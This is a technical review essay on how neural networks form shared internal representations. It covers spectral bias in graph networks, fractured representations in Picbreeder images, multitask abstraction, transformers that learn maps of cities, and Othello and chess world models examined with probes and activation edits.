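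With only a lookup table, the network would have to find the node before the last one, then the node before that, and so on for up to ten steps, without writing out any of them. Training gives no credit for getting only some of those steps right, so learning the whole chain should be extremely hard. Yet the networks succeeded on graphs with as many as 50,000 nodes, in some cases with 100% accuracy. They did this by learning similar embeddings for nodes on the same path, so they could find the right first node by picking the one whose embedding was most similar to the end node's. When the researchers froze the embeddings to prevent this, networks failed at the task.

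Noroozizadeh and colleagues considered several reasons why training might prefer the geometry, and tested each of them:

- The path-finding task might require it. But the geometry also formed when they trained networks only on individual connections.
- The network might be too small for a lookup table. But a network of the width they used can store roughly 160,000 associations, while a graph with 50,000 nodes has only about 100,000 connections, counting both directions. In small graphs, the same networks also learned a lookup table when the embeddings were frozen.
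- The lookup table might be harder to find. In fact it was easier. On a small graph, it took two training steps, while the geometry took about a hundred.
- The geometry might be shorter. But a path-star graph has one fewer connection than it has nodes, so there is no long list of connections to compress. By their calculation, the lookup table needs at most twice as many bits as the geometry, and in some versions exactly the same number. The same is true of the size of the weights.

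The geometry also appeared without weight decay, so neither description length nor the efficiency explanation of grokking, at least in its simple form, accounts for it.

### Where the geometry comes from

To find the source, the researchers studied a much simpler network with only an embedding matrix $V$, used both to represent the input node and to score the answers. Its embeddings lined up with a few of the leading eigenvectors of $A - D$, where $A$ is the graph's adjacency matrix, with a 1 for each connected pair, and $D$ is a diagonal matrix with each node's number of connections.

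A path of four nodes shows what these eigenvectors contain. Apart from a constant vector, which treats all nodes alike, the leading eigenvector is approximately

$$(0.92,\ 0.38,\ -0.38,\ -0.92).$$

It places the four nodes in order along a line. The two ends are furthest apart, although no training example ever mentions both.

The entries of $A^\ell$ count the routes of $\ell$ steps between nodes, and the eigenvectors of $A$ with the largest eigenvalues dominate these counts when $\ell$ is large. A network that keeps mostly these eigenvectors therefore keeps information about long routes, even if it has learned only single steps.

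Earlier explanations of this *spectral bias* assumed a constraint that forces a compact representation, such as embeddings with fewer dimensions than there are nodes. Noroozizadeh and colleagues found the bias in 100-dimensional embeddings of small graphs with fewer than 100 nodes. If each training step changes $V$ in proportion to $CV$, where $C$ depends on the network's current errors, then training stops when $CV = 0$. In their experiments, $V$ gradually lost its components along the lower eigenvectors while $C$ stopped acting on the leading ones, so $CV$ went to zero with only the leading eigenvectors left in $V$. They support this account with experiments and a partial proof.

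The simple network can't store an ordinary lookup table, so it doesn't explain why networks that can store one learn the geometry instead. Noroozizadeh and colleagues leave that question open. Transformers had messier geometries than the simple network, and the researchers suspect this is because transformers mix both kinds of memory. They tested small and medium-sized networks on artificial graphs, so it's unclear how far the result applies to facts in ordinary text. Even with artificial graphs, the training data for large ones had to include every connection in both directions, because of the reversal curse.

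A spectral bias could produce a structure that several tasks can use even when the data never reach the break-even point, which supports the argument for a shared state. But this means that finding such a structure in a network isn't good evidence that training favored a short description. The bias also depends on which items occur together in the data, so it could produce a different structure from the one that makes the tasks simplest.

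### Right outputs, disorganised insides

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) argues that ordinary training often fails to produce shared structure. It proposes that such training tends to produce *fractured entangled representations*. A representation is fractured if the network handles one regularity with several separate mechanisms, and entangled if mechanisms that should be independent affect each other. The opposite is a *unified factored representation*, which encodes each regularity once and keeps independent regularities separate.

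Their main evidence comes from Picbreeder, a former website where people bred images by repeatedly choosing the ones they found interesting. Each image is drawn by a small network that takes a pixel's coordinates and distance from the centre and outputs that pixel's colour. The image covers every possible input, so researchers can also draw each hidden unit's output across all inputs as a picture.

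Kumar and colleagues took a Picbreeder network that draws a roughly symmetrical skull and trained a second network, with the same architecture but random starting weights, to draw the same picture. The results look identical, but the networks produce them very differently. In the Picbreeder network, symmetry appears in the early layers, and some units correspond to features such as the eyes or mouth. In the trained network, symmetry appears only at the output, after 12 layers of irregular patterns.

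Changing a single weight makes the difference easier to see. In the Picbreeder network, one weight opens and closes the skull's mouth and another makes it wink. In the trained network, every such change distorts the image in a meaningless way. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) states more generally that two representations can be equivalent on ordinary inputs and still respond differently to interventions.

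One objection is that the trained network might contain the same features in a different coordinate system, so that looking at individual units would miss them. But the disorder remained when Kumar and colleagues tried another set of coordinates and when they changed weights in random directions. It also remained in networks with a more standard activation function.

Kumar and colleagues' evidence about large language models is weaker. GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three attempts, but got the same sum wrong every time when the objects were chickens, ducks and geese. This suggests that it used different mechanisms for the two questions. GPT-4 answered both correctly, but they acknowledge that we can't tell from the outputs alone whether it had learned one method of adding or had just covered more cases. They also cite work finding that networks trained on Othello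 games learned many local heuristics.

They suggest that the order of learning matters. In the skull's ancestry, symmetry appeared long before anything that looked like a face, so later features could build on it. A network trained directly on the finished image has no such history. They don't claim that gradient descent must produce fractured representations, and they note that evolutionary methods aimed at a fixed target may produce them too. Sakana AI's *The AI Picbreeder Experiment* offers some support for the role of open-ended search. A skull that AI agents bred without a target image was less fractured than one trained directly, though less cleanly organised than the human-bred one.

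### Can ordinary training do better?

Several papers from 2026 test whether this kind of disorder has practical costs, and whether a change in training can prevent it.

Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, studied what happens when a network learns something new from only part of its inputs. Their simplest example is the function $y = |x|$. A network built by hand can compute it as

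$$y = k\,\bigl(\max(0, x) + \max(0, -x)\bigr),$$

with $k = 1$. Changing $k$ changes the slope on both sides at once. The researchers repeatedly trained networks on a different slope and then back on the original one, using only inputs with $x \ge 0$, and measured the damage to the other side. The hand-built networks forgot much less than networks trained from scratch, and networks from Picbreeder had the same advantage on images. The benefit has limits, since a new slope too far from the old one could still break the shared structure.

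The architecture also seems to matter. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the sparse wiring of a Picbreeder network but trained the remaining weights from random values. The retrained network had some symmetrical hidden features but was less orderly than the original. They got a similar improvement by starting with a dense network and repeatedly removing units that duplicated others in the same layer, which in one case cut 5,477 weights to 343. Using fewer weights wasn't enough by itself, since standard pruning methods left networks of the same size with none of this structure. The depth also had to suit the image, and both shallower and deeper networks had less structure.

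Sheppard and colleagues added a direct pressure towards regularity by training a second, small network to compress and reconstruct the first network's activations, and penalising the first network when the reconstruction was poor. Networks trained this way to draw a Picbreeder butterfly had visibly more regular hidden features. The method also sped up grokking. On division modulo 97, the fastest version with weight decay needed about a twelfth as many steps as weight decay alone. Without weight decay, the method could cut the number of steps by a factor of more than 100. If ordinary training already strongly favoured compressible activations, adding this penalty shouldn't make such a large difference.

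The skull experiments count against the premise that training finds the shorter description. Describing one half of a nearly symmetrical image and reflecting it takes fewer bits than describing both halves, but training did not find this shorter description. However, drawing one image is a single task, and the theorem by Zhang and colleagues favours a separate encoding only when there are many tasks.

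The graph networks also had the advantage of one adjustable vector for each node, which every question that began with that node had to use. An image network receives only coordinates, so it has to build any shared feature itself. This may partly explain why order emerged so readily in the graph networks but not in the image networks.

Kumar and colleagues suggest testing this more directly by training one network to draw two skulls, then four, then eight, with an extra input that selects the image. With enough skulls, the network might encode their shared symmetry once, or it might just accumulate more separate mechanisms. They left the experiment for future work.

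## Experiments that add tasks one at a time

Kumar and colleagues' untested proposal is to train one network on more and more skulls, which would vary the number of tasks. Other researchers have done this with simpler tasks. They keep the latent state fixed, train networks on one task, then two, then more, and measure how the internal encoding changes.

### From one classification to ten

Johnston and Fusi (2023), in *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, described each stimulus by five latent variables. They trained a separate network in advance to turn these variables into a scrambled code that varied in about 190 dimensions, and gave the networks they studied only this code. The code kept all the information about the latent variables, but a linear probe for one variable, fitted on half of the possible stimuli, worked much worse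 on the other half.

The main network then had to answer several yes-or-no questions about each stimulus at once. Each question was whether the stimulus lay on a particular side of a randomly oriented plane in the five-dimensional space. After training, Johnston and Fusi repeated the split-half test on the network's last layer before the answers. They call a representation that passes *abstract*. On the three-by-three grid, passing would mean that a probe for the row, fitted only on the left and middle columns, also works in the right column.

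With one task, the layer's activity collapsed onto a single dimension that encoded little beyond the answer. With two tasks, it was mostly two-dimensional. With eight, a linear classifier fitted on half of the stimuli classified more than 90% of the other half correctly. With nine, a linear regression predicted the latent variables with an $R^2$ above 0.8.

Their explanation starts from the error that training minimises. In a simplified network with a linear output layer, the error on a stimulus $x$ is

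$$\tfrac12\,\bigl\|\operatorname{sign}(Ax) - W r(x)\bigr\|^2,$$

where each row of $A$ is the direction of one task's plane, $r(x)$ is the activity in the last layer and $W$ holds the output weights. Gradient descent lowers this error by strengthening a part of $r(x)$ that varies in as many dimensions as the answers do. Because all the planes cut the same five-dimensional space, the answers are correlated, and $P$ tasks on $D$ latent variables vary in only about $\min(P, D)$ dimensions. Three tasks therefore produce about three dimensions, and fifty tasks still produce about five. Narrow layers aren't the cause, since abstract representations also formed when every layer was as wide as the input.

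The networks also kept information that the tasks didn't require. The planes all pass through the centre of the space, so doubling all five latent variables never changes an answer. Nine such planes divide the space into at most 326 regions, so 326 codes would be enough to answer all nine questions. Yet the regression could also recover how large the variables were. That information was in the input, and apparently training didn't remove it.

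Tasks that depend on the same latent state don't always produce an abstract representation. Johnston and Fusi also divided the latent space into boxes and randomly assigned "yes" or "no" to each. The answers to one of these patchwork tasks are of almost no help with another, and networks trained only on patchwork tasks didn't recover the latent variables in abstract form. This fits the theorem by Zhang and colleagues, in which shared training recovers the variables that make the tasks simple, because random patchworks aren't simple in any variables. However, a network trained on 15 plane tasks kept a strongly abstract representation even when also trained on more than 45 patchwork tasks.

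The result held under several other changes. When each plane task applied to only part of the latent space, the networks needed 14 tasks instead of eight or nine. Networks trained by reinforcement learning, which receive only rewards as feedback, formed abstract representations with about ten tasks. For images of chairs and simple shapes, the classifier generalised well and the regression moderately well, although a network already trained to recognise objects processed these images first. The regression failed on the most tangled artificial inputs.

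Trained networks often fall short of a perfectly abstract representation, and Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, worked out one reason. Suppose objects are square or round and red or blue. In the network's activations, one arrow leads from the average red circle to the average red square, and another from the average blue circle to the average blue square. Let $\alpha$ be the cosine of the angle between the two arrows. If $\alpha = 1$, they are parallel, and a probe for shape fitted on red objects should carry over to blue ones. For a two-layer linear network, under some symmetry assumptions, they proved that training ends at

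$$\alpha = \frac{1-\sqrt{\nu_x \nu_y}}{1+\sqrt{\nu_x \nu_y}}.$$

Here $\nu_x$ measures how strongly the input encodes the *combination* of shape and colour (red squares and blue circles against the rest) relative to shape alone, and $\nu_y$ measures the same for the correct answers. If the tasks ask only about shape and colour separately, $\nu_y = 0$ and $\alpha = 1$, however scrambled the input is. But with $\nu_x = 1$, a $\nu_y$ of 0.04 lowers $\alpha$ to 0.67. A few tasks that depend on combinations can therefore distort the encoding noticeably.

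### Fixing a point by its distances

Johnston and Fusi describe what gradient descent tends to strengthen. In *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning*, Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel prove that when data are noisy, any system that answers enough questions optimally must contain an estimate of the latent variables, however it was trained.

In their setting, the latent state is a point $x^*$ in $D$ dimensions. At each time step, the network receives the point plus fresh random noise, passed through a fixed scrambling function that loses no information. Task $i$ is to decide whether $x^*$ lies on the positive side of a boundary, $c_i^\top x^* > b_i$, where $c_i$ has length 1. An optimal system gives the correct probability of "yes" for every task.

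After $t$ observations, the best estimate of $x^*$ is the average of the unscrambled observations, $\mu$. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the correct probability is

$$p_i = \Phi\!\left(\frac{k_i\sqrt{t}}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $k_i$ is the distance from $\mu$ to the boundary (negative on the "no" side) and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Each probability therefore reveals a distance, and enough distances fix the point. Vafidis and colleagues compare this to locating a phone from its distances to several cell towers.

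With two latent variables, $\sigma = 0.2$ and four observations, the average $\mu$ has a standard error of 0.1. The first task asks whether $x_1 > 0$, and the second whether $0.6x_1 + 0.8x_2 > 0$. If the network gives a probability of 84.1% for the first, $\mu$ is one standard error past that boundary, so $\mu_1 = 0.1$. If it gives 97.7% for the second, $\mu$ is two standard errors past that boundary, so $0.6\mu_1 + 0.8\mu_2 = 0.2$. Substituting $\mu_1 = 0.1$ gives $\mu_2 = 0.175$, so the two probabilities determine both coordinates of $\mu$.

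This works if there are at least $D$ tasks and the normals to their boundaries point in $D$ linearly independent directions, which is the condition for task diversity in the linear theory. With fewer independent directions, $\mu$ could move along at least one line without changing any task's answer.

A linear probe should also be able to read the estimate. The network computes each probability by applying an S-shaped function to a weighted sum of its activations. That function has nearly the same shape as $\Phi$, so applying $\Phi^{-1}$ to the probability approximately recovers the weighted sum. If the answers contain small independent errors, the resulting error in the estimate shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of tasks.

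The theorem needs the noise because without it, an optimal system would answer every question with 0% or 100%, and the distances would be lost. In the experiments, adding noise during training lowered the networks' accuracy on the tasks but made their representations generalise better. Networks trained on three tasks with more noise could do as well as networks trained on twelve tasks with less noise.

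However, the proof uses only the network's answers, so it doesn't show that the network uses one encoding to produce them. If two separate networks were each trained on one of the two questions, a linear probe on their combined activations would also recover $\mu$, although neither network encodes it.

The experiments provide better evidence of sharing. Vafidis and colleagues trained recurrent networks on questions about two latent variables, then fitted a linear probe on three quadrants of the latent space and tested it on the fourth. The median $R^2$ was 0.96, compared with a maximum of 0.976 for a perfect estimator given 20 noisy observations. For a network trained on 24 tasks, they also computed how small disturbances to its activity change over time without input. Disturbances persisted in only two directions and faded quickly in all others. A network that kept a separate running tally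 for each task should have had about 24 persistent directions, so this one seems to have stored a single two-dimensional estimate.

With more latent variables, the probe did badly when there were fewer tasks than variables and improved once there were at least as many. Small transformers generalised almost perfectly from that point on, while recurrent networks often needed more tasks.

A related theorem covers latent variables that are categories, such as colours. In *Winner-Take-All bottlenecks enforce disentangled symbolic representations in multi-task learning*, Gutheil, Hitzginger and Legenstein (2026) force all the information through a layer of grouped units, where only the most active unit in each group passes on a signal. They prove that if the groups match the latent variables in number and size, and the network answers enough different questions perfectly, each group must encode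 exactly one variable, with one unit per category. This result depends partly on the layer's structure, because linear tasks alone can determine the features only up to a change of coordinates. When Gutheil and colleagues gave the groups more units than there were categories, one of five networks spread a variable over two groups.

They also varied the number of tasks, using five variables with five categories each. The theorem requires 25 tasks, but 20 were enough in practice, probably because knowing whether a variable is in each of four categories determines whether it is in the fifth. With 20 tasks, three of five networks solved everything perfectly, and with 25, two did. Every network that did so had the predicted encoding. With fewer than 20, no network reached perfect performance, so the experiment can't show what encoding a perfect network would have used. The results also show that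 adding tasks can make the whole set easier to learn.

### When the network knows which question is coming

In these experiments, the network answers all the questions about each input. Vafidis and colleagues also trained a recurrent network on two questions, whether $x_1$ exceeds $x_2$ and whether $x_1 + x_2$ exceeds zero, with a signal indicating which one to answer. Together the two questions depend on both latent variables, but a probe couldn't recover both from the network's activity. The network appeared to track the difference on some trials and the sum on others, in separate regions of its activity space.

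A network that receives the question in advance can discard everything the answer doesn't depend on, as Wentworth's regulator can. But it might need a separate solution for each combination of variables. If each of five variables can enter a question with a plus sign, with a minus sign or not at all, that could mean $3^5 = 243$ solutions, while a shared encoding needs only five dimensions.

Johnston and Fusi found that networks still developed abstract representations when each training example came with the answer to only one task, though they needed 11 to 14 tasks instead of eight or nine. But those networks received no signal indicating which answer would be scored, so they had to produce all of them. Abstraction seems to depend on whether the network receives a signal identifying the task beforehand, not on how many answers are scored at once.

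The question often comes first in a language model's input. When it does, the evidence from recurrent networks suggests we shouldn't expect a shared encoding, but Park's experiments with cities suggest one can form anyway.

### Seven questions about 5,075 cities

Park trained small transformers, with six layers and 128 numbers per token, on text such as "dist(c_0865,c_4879)=769". The name of the task comes first, then the cities' arbitrary numbers, then the answer. When a network learned only one task, the layout of the cities in its activations depended heavily on which task it was:

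| Task | What the network must answer | Layout when trained alone |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | How far apart two cities are | Threads |
| Triangle area | The area between three cities | Arcs |
| Angle | The angle that three cities form | Two-dimensional sheet |
| Compass | The direction from one city to another | Separate clusters |
| Perimeter | The length of an outline through several cities | Two-dimensional sheet |
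| Inside | Whether a city lies within the outline around others | Diffuse cloud |
| Crossing | Whether two line segments cross | None, as training failed |

For six of the seven tasks, a linear probe could still recover longitude and latitude well. So one relational task can be enough to produce a map, as the description-length argument implies. But the map was only part of what the activations contained, and the rest differed greatly from task to task. In each run, the layout hardly changed after about the first 15% of training, even as the answers kept improving.

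Park then trained networks on pairs and triples of tasks and compared their layouts using CKA. For single tasks, the average score between two networks trained on different tasks was as low as 0.48. For pairs, every average was above 0.84, even between networks with no task in common. The score for networks with no shared tasks levelled off at about 0.85 in the later layers, and adding a third task raised it little. Networks trained on the same pair from different random starting weights also became more alike.

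Two of the usual worries about CKA matter less here. Park compared the same layer in each network instead of searching for the best match. Park also used only 256 numbers per city and thousands of cities, so unrelated random activations would score about 0.05. All the networks trained on 42 million examples in total, but those with more tasks saw more distinct examples and repeated each one less often, which could have contributed to the difference.

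Park presents the result as partial support for the multitask scaling hypothesis, on which more tasks leave fewer possible representations. A paper on the same experiments, *Multi-Task Pretraining Drives Representational Convergence*, suggests a more specific interpretation. It reports that a linear map exists in all the networks, and that training on several tasks makes it larger relative to everything else. This alone could raise CKA considerably. Suppose two networks each have a map that takes up two dimensions and unrelated material that takes up two more, all with equal variance. Their CKA is 0.5. If the variance of the map doubles in both, the score rises to

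$$\frac{2 \cdot 2^2}{2 \cdot 2^2 + 2 \cdot 1^2} = 0.8,$$

although neither network has learned anything new about where the cities are. The convergence may therefore consist largely of a shared map crowding out material specific to each task.

The network trained on all seven tasks fits this interpretation. Its *principal components*, the directions in which its activations vary most, show a recognisable map of the world. Principal components can be computed without any coordinates, whereas a probe has to be fitted to the true coordinates. The single-task networks also contained the map, but finding it required such a probe.

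There is also some evidence that each network uses the same encoding for its different tasks. The task's name comes before the cities, so a network could use a different encoding for each task, but Park found that changing the name had a negligible effect on the activations for a city. The recurrent network may have differed because it could calculate whatever it needed from its inputs, whereas Park's networks had to store the locations in their weights, where a second map would take up space.

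### A task that fails alone

Adding tasks can rule out unsuitable representations, and the crossing task shows that it can also help a network learn a task it fails to learn alone. The network never did much better than chance when trained only on crossing, and a probe never found coordinates in its activations. It learned to answer crossing questions well when crossing was paired with any of the other six tasks.

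A shortage of data can't explain this. The network was trained on a million crossing answers, about eight times the number at which a map becomes shorter than a table, and still didn't learn the map. The fourth premise, that training favours the shorter solution, held for crossing only when there was a second task. Park suggests that the network first learns the map from the other task and then uses it for crossing.

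*Small Models, Smarter Learning* (2025) found that small networks learned modular addition more easily when they also trained on tasks such as picking the largest or the middle number. The paper proposes that these easier tasks teach the network properties of numbers, such as their order, that it can then use for addition. Joint training didn't help with a shuffled version of addition that lacked this structure. Pairing hard tasks that shared no such properties often required a larger network. A companion task therefore seems to help because of what it shares with the hard task, not simply because it adds variety.

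### Adding cities that don't exist

If all seven tasks use one map, a new city added through one task should be available to the other six. Park tested this by inventing 100 cities in the Atlantic Ocean and calling the region Atlantis. Park then trained the seven-task network further, or *fine-tuned* it, on 100,000 examples of a single task, each involving at least one new city. The training data also included some old examples so that the network wouldn't lose what it had learned, but no examples of the other six tasks with new cities. After fine-tuning, Park tested the network on all seven tasks using the Atlantis cities.

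The results depended on which task had introduced the new Atlantis cities. Fine-tuning on angles substantially improved the network's performance on every kind of question about them. When the network was fine-tuned on distances instead, it could answer distance questions about these cities but did no better on the other tasks.

The success with angles is strong evidence of sharing, because other tasks could use locations that the network had learned only from angles. That is hard to explain if each task has its own map. Park didn't edit the activations directly, so this result is also the closest these experiments come to a causal intervention. It suggests that the failure with distances comes at least partly from how fine-tuning on distances adds a city.

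Park also fine-tuned the network on each of the 21 pairs of tasks, expecting it to do as well on every question as it had after training on the better of the two tasks alone. Every pair that fell clearly short included the distance task. Training on correct distances to the new cities had made the network worse at other questions about those cities.

A probe fitted only on real cities made errors nearly ten times as large on the new Atlantis cities when the fine-tuning data included distances as when it didn't. The representations of the Atlantis cities lay off the surface that those of the real cities occupied. In a network trained on Atlantis data from the start, the probe located the Atlantis cities as accurately as any others, so their position in the middle of an ocean didn't cause the errors.

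Park hypothesizes that fine-tuning on distances stores the new cities in directions that the other tasks don't use. A small example shows how this can happen even if all tasks share one encoding of the old cities. Each city has two internal numbers, $h_1$ and $h_2$. Task A outputs $h_1$, and task D outputs $h_1 + 3h_2$. For every old city, $h_2$ is zero, so both tasks output $h_1$. A new city starts at $(0, 0)$, and the correct output for both tasks is 1.

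Suppose fine-tuning changes only the new city's two numbers. If it uses task A, gradient descent can lower the error only by raising $h_1$. The city ends up at $(1, 0)$, and the answers to both tasks are right. If it uses task D, each step raises $h_2$ three times as much as $h_1$, because $h_2$ has three times the effect on the answer. The city ends up at $(0.1, 0.3)$. Task D now gives $0.1 + 0.9 = 1$, but task A gives 0.1 instead of 1. No one could have detected this difference between the tasks from the old data, because $h_2$ never varied in it.

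Tasks can therefore share a representation when the network answers questions but not when it learns new facts. Its answers depend on which activations each task reads. Learning favors the changes that lower the error fastest, and these may include directions that played no part in the old answers. The example doesn't explain all of Park's results. If fine-tuning used both tasks, this simple network would eventually reach $(1, 0)$, whereas in Park's network, adding distance to another task did lasting harm.

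Park noticed that CKA could have partly predicted the trouble. Distance was also the task whose single-task networks were least similar to the others by CKA, and pairs of tasks with higher CKA tended to show better transfer of the new cities. This is surprising because the CKA scores came from networks trained on one task each, while the transfer took place inside a network that had learned all seven together. The relationship is noisy, and the evidence linking low CKA to active harm comes from only one task, distance. Park describes the findings as correlational and doesn't claim that making distance more like the other tasks would fix the problem.

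A network with about four times as many parameters showed the same interference from the distance task, so a shortage of parameters probably isn't the cause. But that network was still tiny compared with language models, all of Park's networks had the same architecture, and every fact in their world followed exactly from two coordinates.

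## Board positions inside networks trained on game moves

Unlike Park's networks, which had to store where each city is, a network that continues board games mostly has to compute the position, because the moves determine it. Researchers have studied this case most closely in Othello.

Two players, one black and one white, take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must enclose at least one opposing disc in a straight line (across, down or diagonally) between itself and another disc of its own colour. Every enclosed disc then flips to that colour. A player who has no such move passes.

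Rows run from A to H, top to bottom, and columns from 1 to 8, left to right. The game starts with black discs on D4 and E5 and white discs on D5 and E4. If Black plays C5, the discs on C5 and E5 enclose the white disc on D5, which turns black. If White replies with C4, the discs on C4 and E4 enclose the black disc on D4, which turns white. The record of these two moves is "C5, C4", which omits the disc colours and the two squares where discs flipped, D4 and D5.

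The board is the latent state, and a move list is a partial view of it. At each turn, the list shows only one of the legal moves. If the players choose at random, the best prediction gives every legal move the same probability. The network therefore has to determine whether a move is legal on each of the 60 squares outside the centre, which depends on the lines that run through that square. Every disc lies on lines through many squares, so these 60 calculations need much of the same information, and a shared encoding should avoid a lot of repeated computation.

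### Editing the encoded board

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, only on lists of Othello moves. Each playable square was an arbitrary token, so the tokens did not indicate which squares are neighbours. One version learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, and another from about 112,000 championship games. The first version's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time and the second version's 5.17%, compared with 93% for an untrained network.

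To check whether the network had memorised games, researchers trained another one without the quarter of all possible games that open with C5. It still made errors only 0.02% of the time on move lists it had never seen. But it may have seen some of the same boards, because different orders of moves can lead to the same position.

They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong, not much better than the roughly 27% on an untrained network. Probes with one hidden layer got only 1.7% wrong on the network trained on random games, compared with about 26% on an untrained one.

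To test whether the network uses this board, they adjusted its activations until the probe classified one chosen disc as the other colour. They made these edits at the last move in the list, from a middle layer to the final one, because later layers could still use unedited information if only one layer were changed. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, counting each missing or wrongly included move as an error. Over 1,000 positions, the edits cut the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12.

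In another 1,000 cases, where the edited board was one that no legal game can reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The training data could not have contained these positions, so the network can't have been retrieving stored answers for them.

Li and colleagues also edited one square at a time and measured how much the probability of the network's preferred move changed. In the network trained on random games, the squares with a large effect were almost exactly the ones that made the move legal. We would expect this if the network computed its predictions for different squares from one shared representation of the board, using only the relevant part for each.

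### Mine, yours or empty

The network encodes the board in a simpler form than the failure of linear probes had suggested. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found this form by relabelling the discs from black and white to "mine" for those of the player about to move and "yours" for the opponent's. Linear probes then classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with about 75% when the labels were black, white and empty.

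The choice of labels matters because the colour of a disc depends on a product. Let $m$ be $+1$ for a disc that belongs to the player about to move and $-1$ for an opponent's disc, and let $p$ be $+1$ on Black's turn and $-1$ on White's. The colour is then

$$b = m\,p,$$

where $+1$ means black. No weighted sum of $m$ and $p$ equals their product, so a linear probe can't recover the colour even if the activations encode both numbers perfectly. A probe with a hidden layer can.

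The relative labels also simplify the rules. A move is legal if a line of "yours" discs next to an empty square ends in a "mine" disc, no matter whose turn it is. With black and white labels, every such rule would need two versions. The network encodes the variables that make its tasks simple, as the theorem by Zhang and colleagues would suggest.

The linear encoding also made editing easier. Adding a probe's direction to the activations at every layer was enough to flip a disc, and it reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Nanda and colleagues could also erase discs this way.

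Each square has a direction for each of its three possible states, which makes 192 directions in all. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, asked whether these are separate facts or parts of one structure. Their probe has a vector $r_s$ for each square, a vector $f_c$ for each state ("mine", "yours" or "empty"), and a matrix $B$ that it computes from the activations. Its score for square $s$ being in state $c$ is

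$$r_s^\top B\, f_c.$$

This probe reached 99% accuracy with about 58% as many parameters as the 192 separate directions. Edits based on it worked, even when they changed several squares at once.

Most of the saving arises because only the differences between a square's three scores matter, so two directions per square are enough, and this alone removes a third of the parameters. The geometry of the square vectors is better evidence of structure, because a plot of them shows the rows and columns of the board.

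To predict the next move, the network needs only the legal moves, not the full board. The full board matters for later predictions, because two boards with the same legal moves now may have different ones later. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) compared ordinary training with *myopic* training, in which the activations at each move learn only to predict the next move and not to help with later predictions. The myopic network encoded the board much more weakly. This suggests that networks encode the board partly because it helps them predict later moves, but myopic training was also less stable and produced a worse player, which could have weakened the encoding by itself.

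### Human games and player skill

These results came mainly from networks trained on random games. Networks trained on championship games were harder to probe and edit. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) reports that these networks can also treat the same board differently depending on how the players reached it.

In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) suspected that the championship data set was too small. Karvonen trained transformers on 16 million human chess games, one character at a time. The larger one, with 16 layers, made legal moves 99.8% of the time. By the tenth turn, each of 100 sampled games from this model had a move sequence that did not appear in the training data.

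A linear probe identified the contents of 99.6% of squares, choosing among 13 possibilities, while the best probe on an untrained network of the same size reached 74.7%. Karvonen then deleted a piece that the network was about to move, by subtracting the piece's direction from the activations. This raised the share of the network's moves that were legal on the board without that piece from 40.5% to 92%. The edits also made the positions of other pieces less distinct.

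Unlike random games, human games depend on the players' skill. The move lists didn't include ratings, but a linear probe on the trained network could distinguish games by players rated below 1550 from games by players rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for an untrained network.

The network's choice of moves also depended on this estimate. Karvonen subtracted the average activations for weak players from those for strong players and added the difference to the network's activations. In games that began with 20 random moves, this raised its win rate against a weak setting of the chess program Stockfish from 16.7% to 43.2%. From the normal starting position, the win rate rose only from 69.6% to 72.3%, and subtracting the difference instead cut it to 11.9%. The gain may be larger after random moves because they look like weak play, so the network would otherwise continue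 the game as a weak player would. Skill is then part of the latent state in the same sense as the board, because the next move depends on both.

The Othello results also hold for other architectures, at least for legal play. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven kinds of language model on the game. When trained on all of the random games, each model predicted an illegal move less than 0.1% of the time. Training first on ordinary text gave no consistent advantage and often made the models worse.

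Yuan and Søgaard also fitted linear maps from one model's activations to another's. After mapping, the average cosine similarity was between 69% and 97%, which they take as strong evidence that the models learn similar boards. But the models in this comparison had trained on only 20,000 games, and those trained on random games still predicted illegal moves 24% to 38% of the time. Some of the similarity could come from simpler information, such as the move number. The similarity is therefore weaker evidence for a common board than the edits to individual networks.

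### How much of a probe's score counts

Karvonen's probe on an untrained chess network classified about three-quarters of squares correctly, so a score of 75% can't mean much. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes a scale for reading such scores. The *floor* is the accuracy that someone can reach from a chosen set of simple facts about the input, without the network. The *ceiling* is the best possible accuracy given the whole input. The gap between them is the *headroom*, and the share of it that a probe recovers is

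$$U = \frac{a_{\text{probe}} - a_{\text{floor}}}{a_{\text{ceiling}} - a_{\text{floor}}},$$

where each $a$ is an accuracy.

In Othello, the ceiling is 1 because the moves determine the board. The floor depends on which facts the classifier may use. Garg's classifiers reached 0.62 using only the move number and the square's position, and 0.66 with information about the last few moves as well. When they also had a record of who placed each disc and how long ago, they reached 0.80. That record amounts to a board on which no disc ever flips, so the gap between 0.80 and 1 measures what the flips add.

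| Labels | Floor | Linear probe | Share of headroom | Probe with hidden layer | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | 0.80 | 0.74 | −30% | 0.89 | 45% |
| Mine, theirs, empty | 0.81 | 0.99 | 92% | 0.98 | 92% |

The linear probe for black and white scores below the baseline, so its score gives no evidence that the network computes flips. The linear probe for "mine" and "theirs" closes nearly all of the gap between the baseline and perfect accuracy, which is much stronger evidence.

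The 45% probably understates what the network encodes. Garg trained the probes on about 4,700 positions per square, fewer than in the original work, and treats the results as lower bounds. At the roughly 98% accuracy that Li and colleagues reported, the share would be around 90%. But if simple facts roughly approximated the flips, the floor would be higher and every share lower. Like any measure based on probes, the method complements editing but doesn't replace it.

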